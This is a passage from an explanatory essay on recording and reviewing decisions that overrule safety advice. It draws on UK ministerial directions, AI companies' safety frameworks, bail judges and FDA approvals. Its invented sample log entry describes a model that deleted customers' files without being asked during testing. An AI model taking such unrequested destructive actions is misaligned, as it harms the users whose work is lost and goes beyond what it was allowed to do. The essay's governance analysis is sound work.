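The officer also promptly sends the request, the direction and other relevant papers to the Treasury, two parliamentary committees and the Comptroller and Auditor General, who is Parliament's auditor. The department publishes the request and the direction unless the public interest requires secrecy. If it does, the same recipients still receive the papers, with an estimate of when publication will be possible.

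In a company's terms, the accounting officer is the recommender and the minister is the approver. The officer can't stop the minister but can make her sign the decision. The officer also sends the papers to the overseer, so the minister can't hide an override by failing to mention it. A direction does not make an unlawful act lawful, and if circumstances change, the officer has to consider whether the minister needs to give a new one.

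The direction on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda is a good example. On 13 April 2022, the permanent secretary at the Home Office wrote to the home secretary, Priti Patel, that the scheme was regular, proper and feasible (Rycroft, 2022, *Letter from Matthew Rycroft to Rt Hon Priti Patel (accessible)*). But he said it would be good value only if it deterred people from entering the country illegally, and he did not believe anyone could get enough evidence to show that it would. He added that the scheme might still work and that Patel was entitled to make that judgement.

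She did so the same day. Patel (2022), in *Response from Rt Hon Priti Patel to Matthew Rycroft (accessible)*, accepted that the government could not accurately model the deterrent effect from the start. She argued that without action, costs would keep rising and people would keep dying, and that it would be imprudent to let a lack of modelling delay the policy. The government published both letters three days later.

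The scheme ran for more than two years and sent four volunteers and no asylum seekers to Rwanda, according to the Home Office (2024), which was by then under a different government. Migration Observatory's *The uncertain financial implications of the UK’s Rwanda policy* puts the cost up to June 2024 at £715 million, including £290 million in payments to Rwanda. The total also covers spending on the Illegal Migration Act 2023.

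The letters are public, so anyone can check what Patel and Rycroft each expected. Patel believed the policy would reduce illegal migration, but she gave no figure or date. No asylum seekers were sent, so the deterrent was never really tested. Rycroft's doubts about value look justified, but he had also found the scheme regular and feasible, and the UK Supreme Court ruled it unlawful in November 2023.

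In a more recent example, from February 2026, the permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office asked the prime minister for a direction on a severance payment to Chris Wormald, who was leaving his post as Cabinet Secretary. Little (2026), in *Letter from Cat Little CB*, could not conclude whether the payment was good value. She suggested that the prime minister could consider the public interest in settling the matter and in avoiding distraction from the work of government. Starmer (2026), in *Letter from the Prime Minister to Cat Little CB*, repeated those two considerations the same day and said he was satisfied. Even when everybody follows the procedure, a reader can't tell what the approver himself thought if the recommender supplied his reasons.

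Part of that request was also a formality. The Cabinet Secretary manages the permanent secretaries, so by precedent the prime minister authorises such payments to avoid a conflict of interest. Some directions therefore record a change of decision-maker more than a disagreement.

### Whether directions deter poor decisions

Directions are rare. A Treasury minister, Smith (2000), gave Parliament figures that add up to 26 between 1990 and July 2000, with no more than five in any year. By mid-2015 the total since 1990 had reached 55, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. The official collection, *Ministerial Directions*, has none for 2011 to 2014. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021) counts seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, most of the 2020 ones about support for businesses during the pandemic. Recent public counts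 are minimums because the government does not publish information on confidential directions. Murray (2026) confirmed this for the Treasury in *Ministerial Powers*.

Defenders of the procedure can argue that the numbers are low because the procedure works. A minister who expects a published letter has good reason to change course before the official writes it. The Institute for Government (2021) notes that ministers normally pursue other options when civil servants warn that a policy may be poor value or hard to carry out.

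But directions would also be rare if officials kept quiet. The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers’ money* (2016) accepts that the threat of a direction can prevent poor decisions and that private discussions about one may have an "invisible" good influence, but says there is no way of knowing how systematically this happens. It also lists major projects that went ahead without a direction despite clear concerns about value, including a national IT programme for the health service and a payment scheme for farmers. Officials appeared to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because doing so can damage their careers. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in a report quoted by Local Government Lawyer, also called directions "few and far between" despite officials' concerns.

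These projects are better evidence than the counts. If the threat of a direction reliably stopped poor projects, few expensive failures would have raised clear concerns without leading to a direction. The procedure probably still deters some poor decisions, since a minister who drops a plan after a quiet warning leaves no public trace. But a serious weakness is that a worried official has to choose to start it.

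A company can avoid that weakness by opening an entry automatically when the advice and the decision differ. It can also record some of the invisible influence by having the recommender add a two-line note to the log whenever a team withdraws or changes a release after learning that the recommender will refuse it. After a few years, the company will have some idea of how often a warning was enough.

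The Treasury now also requires accounting officers to write an assessment against the four standards for every project in the government's major projects portfolio, whether or not they object, and to publish a summary. This makes it harder to stay silent about doubts, because an official who has them must either write them down or sign a document that leaves them out.

Northern Ireland has a similar system but has had the opposite problem. Ministers there issued 69 directions between January 2020 and October 2022, covering £1.9 billion of budgeted spending, and 51 of them resulted from the pandemic. When the Northern Ireland Audit Office reported on them, 14 had not yet been examined by any Public Accounts Committee. A company that expects many overrides should check how many its overseer has time to read.

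### What AI companies promise to record

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI documents the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for the decision to deploy. An employee who compared the two could discover that the company had released a model against the group's advice, but only if she had asked for the summary. The framework does not require leadership to record why it rejected a recommendation, and it does not provide for written dissent within the group.

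In its later framework for regulators, OpenAI says it documents why a model's risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Such conditions are worth recording in any override log so that later readers know when to reopen the decision. The advisory group's recommendations inform the justification, but OpenAI does not promise to mention where it departs from them.

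Anthropic sends its overseers more without being asked, including the internal feedback on each Risk Report. That feedback is the closest either company comes to a recorded dissent. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted final report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. A critic whose objection was dropped from the argument therefore has a good chance of noticing.

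If Anthropic begins using a significantly riskier model internally between two Risk Reports, the next Risk Report must also discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable given what has happened since. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. The company documents each report and its findings, and updates the Board on these reports every quarter.

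About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that the Board received the internal feedback but would not judge whether the executives were right to dismiss it.

At Anthropic, a disagreement between the experts and the executives may appear only in the internal feedback. A company that copies this arrangement could have the drafters sign a one-line recommendation before the executives see the report.

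### What the law requires

OpenAI wrote its framework for regulators to meet rules that include the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's SB 53. Companies sign the Code voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signatories assign responsibility for severe risks throughout the company, including for independent assurance that the process works. They report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They also explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable and how they decided to go ahead. A full explanation would include any objections from safety advisers, but the Code does not explicitly require this.

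SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including their internal governance practices, and to follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not punish employees who report serious dangers. The law does not require an outside audit.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

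None of the four appears to require a log of overrides. Incident reports reveal an override only if something goes wrong afterwards and the company connects the two. An auditor can examine how a company handled advice only if someone recorded it.

A company can go further by promising in its published framework to keep an override log. SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, so the promise would be legally binding in California. Cautious lawyers may advise against making it for that reason.

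### The danger that a court will read it

Lawyers have a stronger objection to the log, which is that the other side in a lawsuit can subpoena it. An entry in which an executive accepts a known risk of harm could be the most damaging evidence in the case. If staff expect this, they will write less and settle the difficult points by phone. The log will then fill with bland entries, and the company may learn less from it than it would have from an honest conversation.

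Going without a log does not remove this danger. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the state relied on employees' messages and other people's notes of what Mark Zuckerberg wanted. In the Musk trial, former colleagues testified from memory about what Sam Altman had told them. A company without a log still leaves evidence, much of it from people who saw only part of the decision.

A good entry can also help a company defend itself in a negligence case. Courts often ask whether the company took reasonable care, and an entry written before the launch can show that it knew of a risk, considered the alternatives and took precautions. The same entry will hurt a company that had no good reason for going ahead, because it proves that the company knew of the risk. It is hard to design a log that protects the careful company without also protecting the one that had no good reason, and doing so would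 reduce safety.

Some companies may try to keep the log secret by sending every entry through a lawyer. In the United States, legal privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but a routine business record does not become privileged because a lawyer received a copy. A company that treats the log as privileged could also be reluctant to show it to outside reviewers, since sharing a privileged document can end the protection. Keeping the log factual and putting questions about liability in a separate memo to the lawyers is better.

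Keeping entries short also helps. The British letters contain the official's finding and the minister's reasons, but leave out most of the discussion behind them. Rycroft knew that the government would probably publish his letter, and he still wrote plainly that the evidence was insufficient. The National Audit Office's findings suggest that exposure may do more to stop officials from starting a record than to make the record vague, which is another reason for a company to open entries automatically.

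Legislators could reduce the risk. In American health care, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps certain analyses of medical errors out of most lawsuits so that hospitals will share them, while ordinary patient records remain available. The act does not cover AI companies, but a similar law could protect later reviews of an override and leave the original decision open to the courts. Until then, a company should decide in advance how long to keep entries and stop deleting them once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, because courts can punish the destruction of evidence.

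### Who sees an entry

The recommender should see the entry before anyone else relies on it and be able to correct any misstatement of the advice. The recommender should then send it to the overseer, as in the British system. If the approver sends it, she can choose when the overseer learns of the override and how it is presented.

The product team needs the decision and the reasons, but should not see the reviewers' private verdicts, because it would then know whom to lobby next time. Staff can receive a short summary of each override. Once a year, an outside reviewer should have access to everything, including old drafts. If an entry describes a security weakness or a dangerous technique, the company can put that detail in a restricted annex with a date for reconsidering the restriction.

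Nobody should be able to rewrite an entry after the launch. People who find a mistake can add a dated correction below the original.

### A sample entry

The entry below is for the invented company whose chief operating officer released a model with access to customers' files. Her prediction includes a number, a date and a way of counting, so it can be proved wrong. In testing, the model deleted files without being asked in 4 of 200 tasks, or 20 per 1,000. She expects no more than 1 per 1,000 in real use. A random sample of 2,000 customer tasks should contain about 2 such cases if the true rate is 1 per 1,000, and about 40 if it matches the rate in testing. The first 500 tasks should contain fewer than 1 case on average at the lower rate and about 10 at the higher one, so the company can set an early limit of 3 for switching the feature off.

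| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release | Office assistant, new model, with permission to change customers' files |
| Kind of override | Condition dropped. The recommendation also changed before the group made it formally |
| Roles | Proposer: product team. Recommender: safety group. Approver: chief operating officer |
| Request received | 21 September |
| First draft of advice | 2 October: refuse until we know why the model deletes files |
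| Change to draft | 8 October, by the head of the safety group: approve without file access. Reason: this removes the immediate danger. New test evidence: none |
| Formal recommendation | 9 October: release only without the ability to change customers' files. The model deleted files without being asked in 4 of 200 long tasks, and we don't know the cause |
| Dissent | One of five reviewers: wait two weeks. The deletions may be a sign that the model also exceeds its instructions in other ways |
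| Decision | 12 October: release on 14 October with file access. Extra monitoring replaces the condition |
| Approver's reasons | Three of the four deletions were in a test folder labelled "temporary", so I think the set-up caused most of them. We can restore deleted files from backups for 30 days. We have also promised customers this feature, and a delay would cost us sales |
| Risk accepted | If I am wrong, some customers will lose access to their work for up to a day, and a few may not notice a deletion until the backup has expired |
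| Approver's prediction | Up to 13 November, the model will delete files without being asked in no more than 1 in 1,000 long tasks. I am 80% confident |
| Recommender's prediction | Between 5 and 50 in 1,000, if customers' tasks resemble our tests |
| How we will count | The safety group checks a random 2,000 long tasks from customers who have agreed to this |
| When to stop | If the first 500 tasks checked include 3 or more such cases, the safety official on duty switches off file access |
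| Owner of the monitoring | Head of operations, until 13 November |
| Who has received this entry | Chair of the board's risk committee, from the safety group, on 12 October. Staff receive a summary on 15 October |
| Review date | 18 November, by the risk committee |
| Outcome | To fill in at the review |

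## Reviewing overrides: were they better than the recommendations?

An override log is useful only if someone later compares the decisions with their outcomes. No AI company seems to have published such a comparison. Researchers have done this for hiring managers and bail judges, and others have counted how often the FDA departs from its advisers' votes.

### Managers who hired against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire anyone they wanted. The test contained useful information, since people hired after a site adopted it stayed about 25% longer. This matters because the typical worker left after 99 days.

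Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while an applicant to whom the test gave a better colour went unhired. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with that month's applicants, to avoid penalising managers who had few green applicants. The average rate was 22%. Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) had hires who stayed 6–7% less time. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it didn't capture, those with higher rates should have had hires who stayed longer.

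The main weakness is that the data do not include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would seem to have overruled the test. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, when such cases are less likely. They also looked at some applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Among those passed over for a red applicant, greens stayed 14% longer than the red applicant and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow applicant stayed only 4% longer than the yellow one, a difference that could be due to chance.

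Data from the six firms that measured output per hour showed no sign that exceptions made workers more productive, so managers don't seem to have gained speed in exchange for less loyalty. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's judgement may be more valuable in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

### Judges who departed from an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention before trial. Judges overruled 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. By law they could consider only whether the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence, so success was much easier to define than it is for an AI release.

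Judges' overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can see how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. When Angelova and colleagues simply assumed the best and then the worst about these defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this down by using the way the court assigned cases. Defendants were assigned to judges largely by chance, so the judges on a given shift saw similar people. Some judges released almost everyone below a certain risk score, and their cases show roughly how that whole group behaves, including the kind of people stricter judges locked up. From these cases, the researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm alone had chosen whom to release. They had it release the same share of defendants as each judge did, because a judge who releases very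 few people will see little misconduct however badly she chooses.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, and nearly 70% of them would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The better judges were hard to tell from the others. They had similar experience and politics, though fewer had worked in law enforcement, and they overruled the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted when a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent offence,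 detaining more low-risk people who had nothing to do with it.

Both studies suggest that a person with the final say does not usually improve on the advice. But the recommender in each was a formula fitted to the outcomes of many earlier cases. A safety group has far fewer past releases to learn from, so an approver who overrules it has a better chance of being right than a manager who overrules a good test. The approver probably has less practice than a bail judge, though.

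### How often the FDA departs from its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a closer parallel, because its advisers are people who weigh evidence about new products. It can ask a committee of outside experts to vote in public on a question, and it does not have to follow the vote.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, looked at 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's advice 22% of the time, and in three quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reports that 48 of the 62 stricter decisions concerned new products, and that the FDA later approved 29 of the 48. In 12 of the 21 more lenient decisions, the FDA did not take a safety measure, such as adding a new warning,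 within a year.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered 409 meetings on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021 and found that the FDA had followed 88% of the votes. Yet the paper concludes that when the FDA disagreed with its advisers, it was more likely than they were to favour approval. The paper's figures for new drugs explain most of the contradiction.

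| New drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Committee against, FDA did not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| FDA stricter than the committee | 22 | 5 |
| FDA more lenient than the committee | 8 | 20 |

(The later count leaves out eight votes that a second vote replaced.)

A year after its advisers vote, the FDA looks cautious because it has not yet approved some of the drugs they favored. Over a longer period, it approves most of those drugs and a third of the ones they voted against. Many of the late approvals probably rested on new evidence and so did not really overrule the advisers, although the FDA rarely asked the committee to look again. Anyone reviewing a company's log must likewise decide whether a later approval counts as an override. If the safety group advises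 refusal in March and the company releases a repaired model in September, the log should record a refusal that followed the advice, then a new decision with its own recommendation.

Neither study tries to work out who was right. For that, it helps to follow individual drugs.

### Two drugs that officials approved over their reviewers' objections

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that affects children, nearly all boys. They lack a protein called dystrophin, gradually lose the use of their muscles and die early. In 2016 the FDA had to decide on eteplirsen, a Sarepta drug meant to restore some dystrophin in about 13% of patients. Sarepta wanted accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug based on its effect on a laboratory measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit.

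The evidence was thin, as FDA's *Summary Review* (2016) records. The main study had 12 patients. In another study, the drug raised dystrophin by only about 0.2% to 0.3% of the normal level. The review staff did not think this increase was likely to help anyone, and the advisory committee voted 7–6 against accelerated approval.

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled them. She argued that regulators work hard to avoid approving drugs that fail, but give little thought to the harm patients suffer when a drug that works is refused. She told an internal board that she had been leaning towards approval since 2014, the year before Sarepta applied. Ellis Unger, a senior review official, appealed. The board found that the FDA had followed its procedures, but urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science himself or have an expert panel do so. Califf deferred to Woodcock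 because he had no more technical expertise than the people already involved, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. He also concluded that she had not given in to public pressure, BioPharma Dive reported.

Woodcock said the FDA would "eagerly await" the confirmatory trial, Fortune (2016) reported. Ten years later, it is still unclear who was right. In June 2026, Sarepta still listed eteplirsen under accelerated approval. According to a MedPath summary of one follow-up study, patients on the drug kept walking until a median age of 15.3 years, versus 11.3 in a comparison group. But the groups were not randomized, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

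Two sister drugs, which work the same way on other mutations, did go through a randomised trial. *Two of Sarepta's DMD drugs fail to meet primary endpoint* (Beaney, 2025) reported that the trial took nine years and that the drugs did not clearly beat a placebo at helping patients climb stairs. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the drugs did nothing, was 0.309, according to Sarepta. It fell to 0.050 after the company left out 23 participants whose first measurements fell in the worst of the pandemic. The company had also changed the trial's main measure less than a year before the results, as Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs* noted. There may have been good reasons for both changes, but readers can't take the second p-value at face value. The FDA is due to decide on full approval for the two drugs by 28 February 2027,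 according to BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs*.

The second case, which moved faster, involved Elevidys, a gene therapy for the same disease, also from Sarepta. In 2023 the FDA approved it for children aged 4 and 5 who could still walk. Sarepta then asked for a much wider approval, although its trial of 125 boys had missed its main goal. Treated boys scored only 0.65 points higher than the placebo group on a scale of movement (p = 0.24). They did better on some secondary measures, such as getting up from the floor 0.64 seconds faster (p = 0.0025).

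BioPharma Dive reported that three review teams and two top officials advised against the wider approval. Peter Marks, the director of the centre responsible, overruled them in June 2024. In his *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Marks accepted that the trial had failed on its main measure but found the secondary results "compelling". He gave full approval for patients aged 4 and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. The evidence for patients who could not walk was far weaker, with arm movement data from only six of them.

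In March and June 2025, two patients died after liver damage linked to the therapy. According to BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment*, the FDA then paused treatment for patients who could not walk. In November it limited the approval to patients who could walk and added its most serious warning. Two months later, Sarepta announced that after three years the 52 treated boys in its trial were declining at least 70% more slowly than 73 untreated patients on two measures of movement. Because the boys in the placebo group had also received the therapy by then, the 73 came from outside the trial and the comparison was not randomised.

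Marks's Elevidys override combined two decisions in one memo. The approval for children who can walk looks more defensible now than it did in 2024, though the evidence is still not conclusive. The FDA has since reversed the approval for children who cannot walk. A log should split such an override into two entries, because a single verdict would be wrong about one of the decisions.

The reviewers objected that the data on benefit were insufficient and conflicting, and Marks wrote that he agreed with them about safety, so their objection was not a warning about the deaths. Following their advice would have kept the therapy from many of the patients who later could not have it, but mainly because of doubts about benefit, not safety.

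### Reading a log of 120 decisions

Suppose a company has logged 120 decisions in three years. A release that drops one of the recommender's conditions counts as a release against advice. An incident is any harm within six months of launch that was serious enough for a written report. The period is the same for every release because older releases would otherwise have had more time to go wrong.

| | Approver released | Approver refused |
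|---|---|---|
| Recommender advised release | 90 (6 incidents) | 6 |
| Recommender advised refusal | 12 (4 incidents) | 12 |

The approver overrode 18 recommendations, or 15%. She overruled half of the 24 recommendations against release but only 6% of the 96 in favor. Bail judges were also much more likely to overrule the algorithm when its recommendation was detention, though they faced no launch deadline.

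Of the 12 releases made against advice, 4 (33%) led to an incident, compared with 6 of the 90 (6.7%) made as advised. If both kinds of release were equally risky, the overrides would have had 1.2 of the 10 incidents on average, and 4 or more only about 1.6% of the time (one-sided Fisher exact test). The gap is probably not due to chance, but its size is much less certain, since 4 incidents in 12 releases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 65%.

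A review after a single year would have far less evidence. Suppose that year had 1 incident in 4 releases made against advice and 2 in 30 made as advised, for rates of 25% and 6.7%. Although that difference looks nearly as alarming, it is almost no evidence that overrides are riskier, because a result at least this bad for them would occur about 32% of the time if both kinds of release were equally risky. Even with 2 incidents in the 4 overrides, that probability would be about 6%.

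### Why the overrides may still have been right

The three-year result is good evidence that the safety group can tell risky releases from safe ones, but much weaker evidence that the approver was wrong. The group objected to those 12 releases because they looked dangerous, so we should expect those releases to go wrong more often than the rest even if she picked the best of the 24.

One partial remedy is to compare like with like. Suppose the log also records whether each system could act without a person's approval.

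| | Released as advised | Released against advice |
|---|---|---|
| Could act without approval | 4 incidents in 15 (27%) | 4 incidents in 10 (40%) |
| Could not | 2 incidents in 75 (3%) | 0 incidents in 2 |

Among systems that could act alone, the gap shrinks to 40% versus 27%, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time. Most of the original difference came from the kind of system. The company should choose which feature to divide the systems by before it looks at the incidents, because someone who tries enough features will find one that makes the gap disappear.

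Even a perfect match between the overrides and the releases made as advised would not show whether the overrides were right, because the alternative to an override is a refusal, not a safer release. If the company had followed the advice on all 12, it would have avoided 4 incidents and lost 8 releases that went well. The overrides were worth making if an incident does less than twice as much harm as a successful release does good. For the releases made as advised, the threshold is 14 times (84 successes for 6 incidents). A company that sells a spelling checker might accept two successes per incident, but one whose incidents include leaked medical records should not.

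The log contains no outcomes for the 18 refusals, which include 6 releases that the approver stopped although the safety group had supported them. If those 6 were as safe as the other releases the group supported, she prevented 0.4 incidents on average and gave up 5.6 good releases. If she had spotted something the group missed, she may have prevented several incidents. Because refused releases cause no incidents, the log can't show whether she judged danger well or was too cautious.

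The company can learn a little about these cases. It can keep testing a refused model internally, where a fault harms nobody outside the company. It can also follow any refused system that it later releases without major changes, roughly as Hoffman and colleagues did with passed-over applicants. Assigning files to approvers at random, as the bail court more or less did, would help in principle. But even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues considered their estimates too imprecise to grade most judges individually.

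Delay can do harm too, as Woodcock argued. Often the safety group is in effect advising the company to wait. If each of the 12 releases would have gone ahead safely after two more months of work, the overrides gained 24 months of earlier use in total and caused 4 avoidable incidents. Whether that was worthwhile depends on the product. Waiting two months for a better autocomplete does little harm, but waiting two months to repair a faulty model may do more damage than the repair could.

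Finally, a company watches its overrides more closely than the releases that followed the advice. The approver in the earlier example added monitoring when she dropped the safety group's condition, and extra monitoring finds faults that would go unnoticed elsewhere. A fair comparison needs the same checks on a sample of those other releases.

### What a small organisation can do instead

A company with four overrides a year will need a long time to collect enough cases for its incident rates to be informative. It can learn more, and sooner, by reviewing the reasoning behind each decision.

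Hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was predictable once you know it happened, makes overrides hard to judge fairly. The same reasons look reckless after an incident and shrewd after six quiet months, so the person who judges them should not know the outcome. The easiest way to ensure this is to review each override within two weeks of the decision, before there is an outcome. For older entries, someone can remove everything dated after the decision and send the rest to a reviewer outside the company. The reviewer should get every override, or a random selection, because a set made up only of failures reveals the outcome.

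The reviewer can answer a few fixed questions:

- Did the approver answer the recommender's actual objection?
- Did she have evidence that the recommender lacked?
- Would her reasons justify the prediction she made?
- Was there a cheaper way to get most of the benefit, such as a smaller launch?

Even without knowing what happened in November, a reviewer asking the last two questions would have found problems in the chief operating officer's entry about the office assistant. She blamed the test set-up for most of the 4 deletions in 200 test tasks. Even if it caused three of them, that leaves 1 in 200, or 5 per 1,000, and she was 80% confident that the rate would be no more than 1 per 1,000. The remaining deletion could have been bad luck, but her reason does not justify that much confidence. A reviewer could also ask why she didn't start with a few hundred customers who had agreed to test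 the feature.

Reviewers can also learn from a few cases by scoring written predictions. One simple measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the officer's 80% prediction comes true, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it fails, she scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

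Suppose the safety group checks the 2,000 customer tasks and finds 7 unrequested deletions, or 3.5 per 1,000. Two of them were in the first 500 tasks, which is below the limit for switching the feature off. If the true rate were 1 per 1,000, a sample of this size would contain 7 or more deletions less than once in 200 times, so her prediction almost certainly failed and she scores 0.64. The safety group predicted a rate between 5 and 50 per 1,000. The low end of that range may still be right, since a true rate of 5 per 1,000 would produce 7 or fewer deletions about 22% of the time. But the group gave no probability, so nobody can score its prediction. Both sides should answer the same question on the form, such as "How likely is it that the rate will be above 1 per 1,000?"

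One prediction is weak evidence, but each decision can include three or four, so they build up much faster than incidents. An approver who is right about as often as she expects will get about 8 out of 10 predictions right when she says 80%. She would get 5 or fewer right only about 3% of the time, so ten such predictions are enough to expose serious overconfidence. The recommender should choose at least half of the questions, because an approver who picks her own can fill the form with easy ones. The form must also fix the measure and the date in advance. Otherwise the company, like a reader of Sarepta's trial results, will have to guess how much the later changes helped.

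The company should also collect predictions for releases that followed the advice. If the approver forecasts well in ordinary cases but badly when she overrules a refusal, she may be letting the launch date affect her judgement.

The company can also count overrides by direction and by person. Suppose two executives share the approvals in the 120-decision log. One overruled 10 of the 12 refusals that reached her, and the other overruled 2 of 12. If their cases were similar, a gap this large would occur by chance well under 1% of the time, so they almost certainly apply different standards. A product team that notices the difference will try to send its files to the first executive. The company therefore has a good reason to give both executives the same five old files and ask them to explain where they differ.

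The number of overrides isn't enough to tell whether the approver or the recommender is right, since the better and worse bail judges overruled the algorithm about equally often. The approver's reasons may be more informative. A reviewer can sort the logged reasons into new evidence about the model, disagreement about how much risk is acceptable, commercial need, and reactions to recent events. If most overrides are for commercial need, the company should look closely at the approver's incentives. If refusals cluster in the month after another company's scandal, the approver may be reacting like the judges who detained low-risk people because of somebody else's crime.

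### When nobody overrides anything

An override rate of zero can mean that the recommender gives good advice and the approver agrees after studying the file. It can also mean that the approver rubber-stamps recommendations, that the safety group recommends only what the approver will accept, or that teams withdraw weak proposals after a quiet warning.

A record with no overrides is sometimes just luck. An approver who reads every file carefully and disagrees with 5% of recommendations would still have about a 13% chance of making no overrides in a year of 40 decisions. Over three years and 120 decisions, that chance falls to 0.2%.

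People may also follow advice because it protects them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases, possibly because a judge who follows a recommendation has less to fear if the defendant reoffends. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before they stood for re-election, but misconduct hardly changed. A company that starts publishing its override rate, or pays executives to keep it low, should expect fewer overrides whether or not decisions improve.

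The override rate also depends on which questions the company asks. The FDA's agreement with its committees stayed high while the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues could not tell whether the agency had become more selective, wanted to save time or was relying on other sources. An approver who can decide when to ask for advice can avoid overrides by not asking when she expects a no. The company should therefore report how many releases had no recommendation alongside the override rate.

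To interpret a low override rate, the overseer can check the reviewers' private verdicts for disagreement that never reached the approver, or ask an outside expert to decide ten old files again without seeing the original decisions. If the expert would have refused three of them, the company has specific cases to discuss.

A more direct test is to occasionally send the approver a file with a serious flaw planted in it, such as a favourable recommendation that contradicts its own test results. She should know that such files exist, and the overseer must stop the process before anything launches. Any approver could miss one flaw, but one who normally catches half of them would miss four in a row only about 6% of the time.
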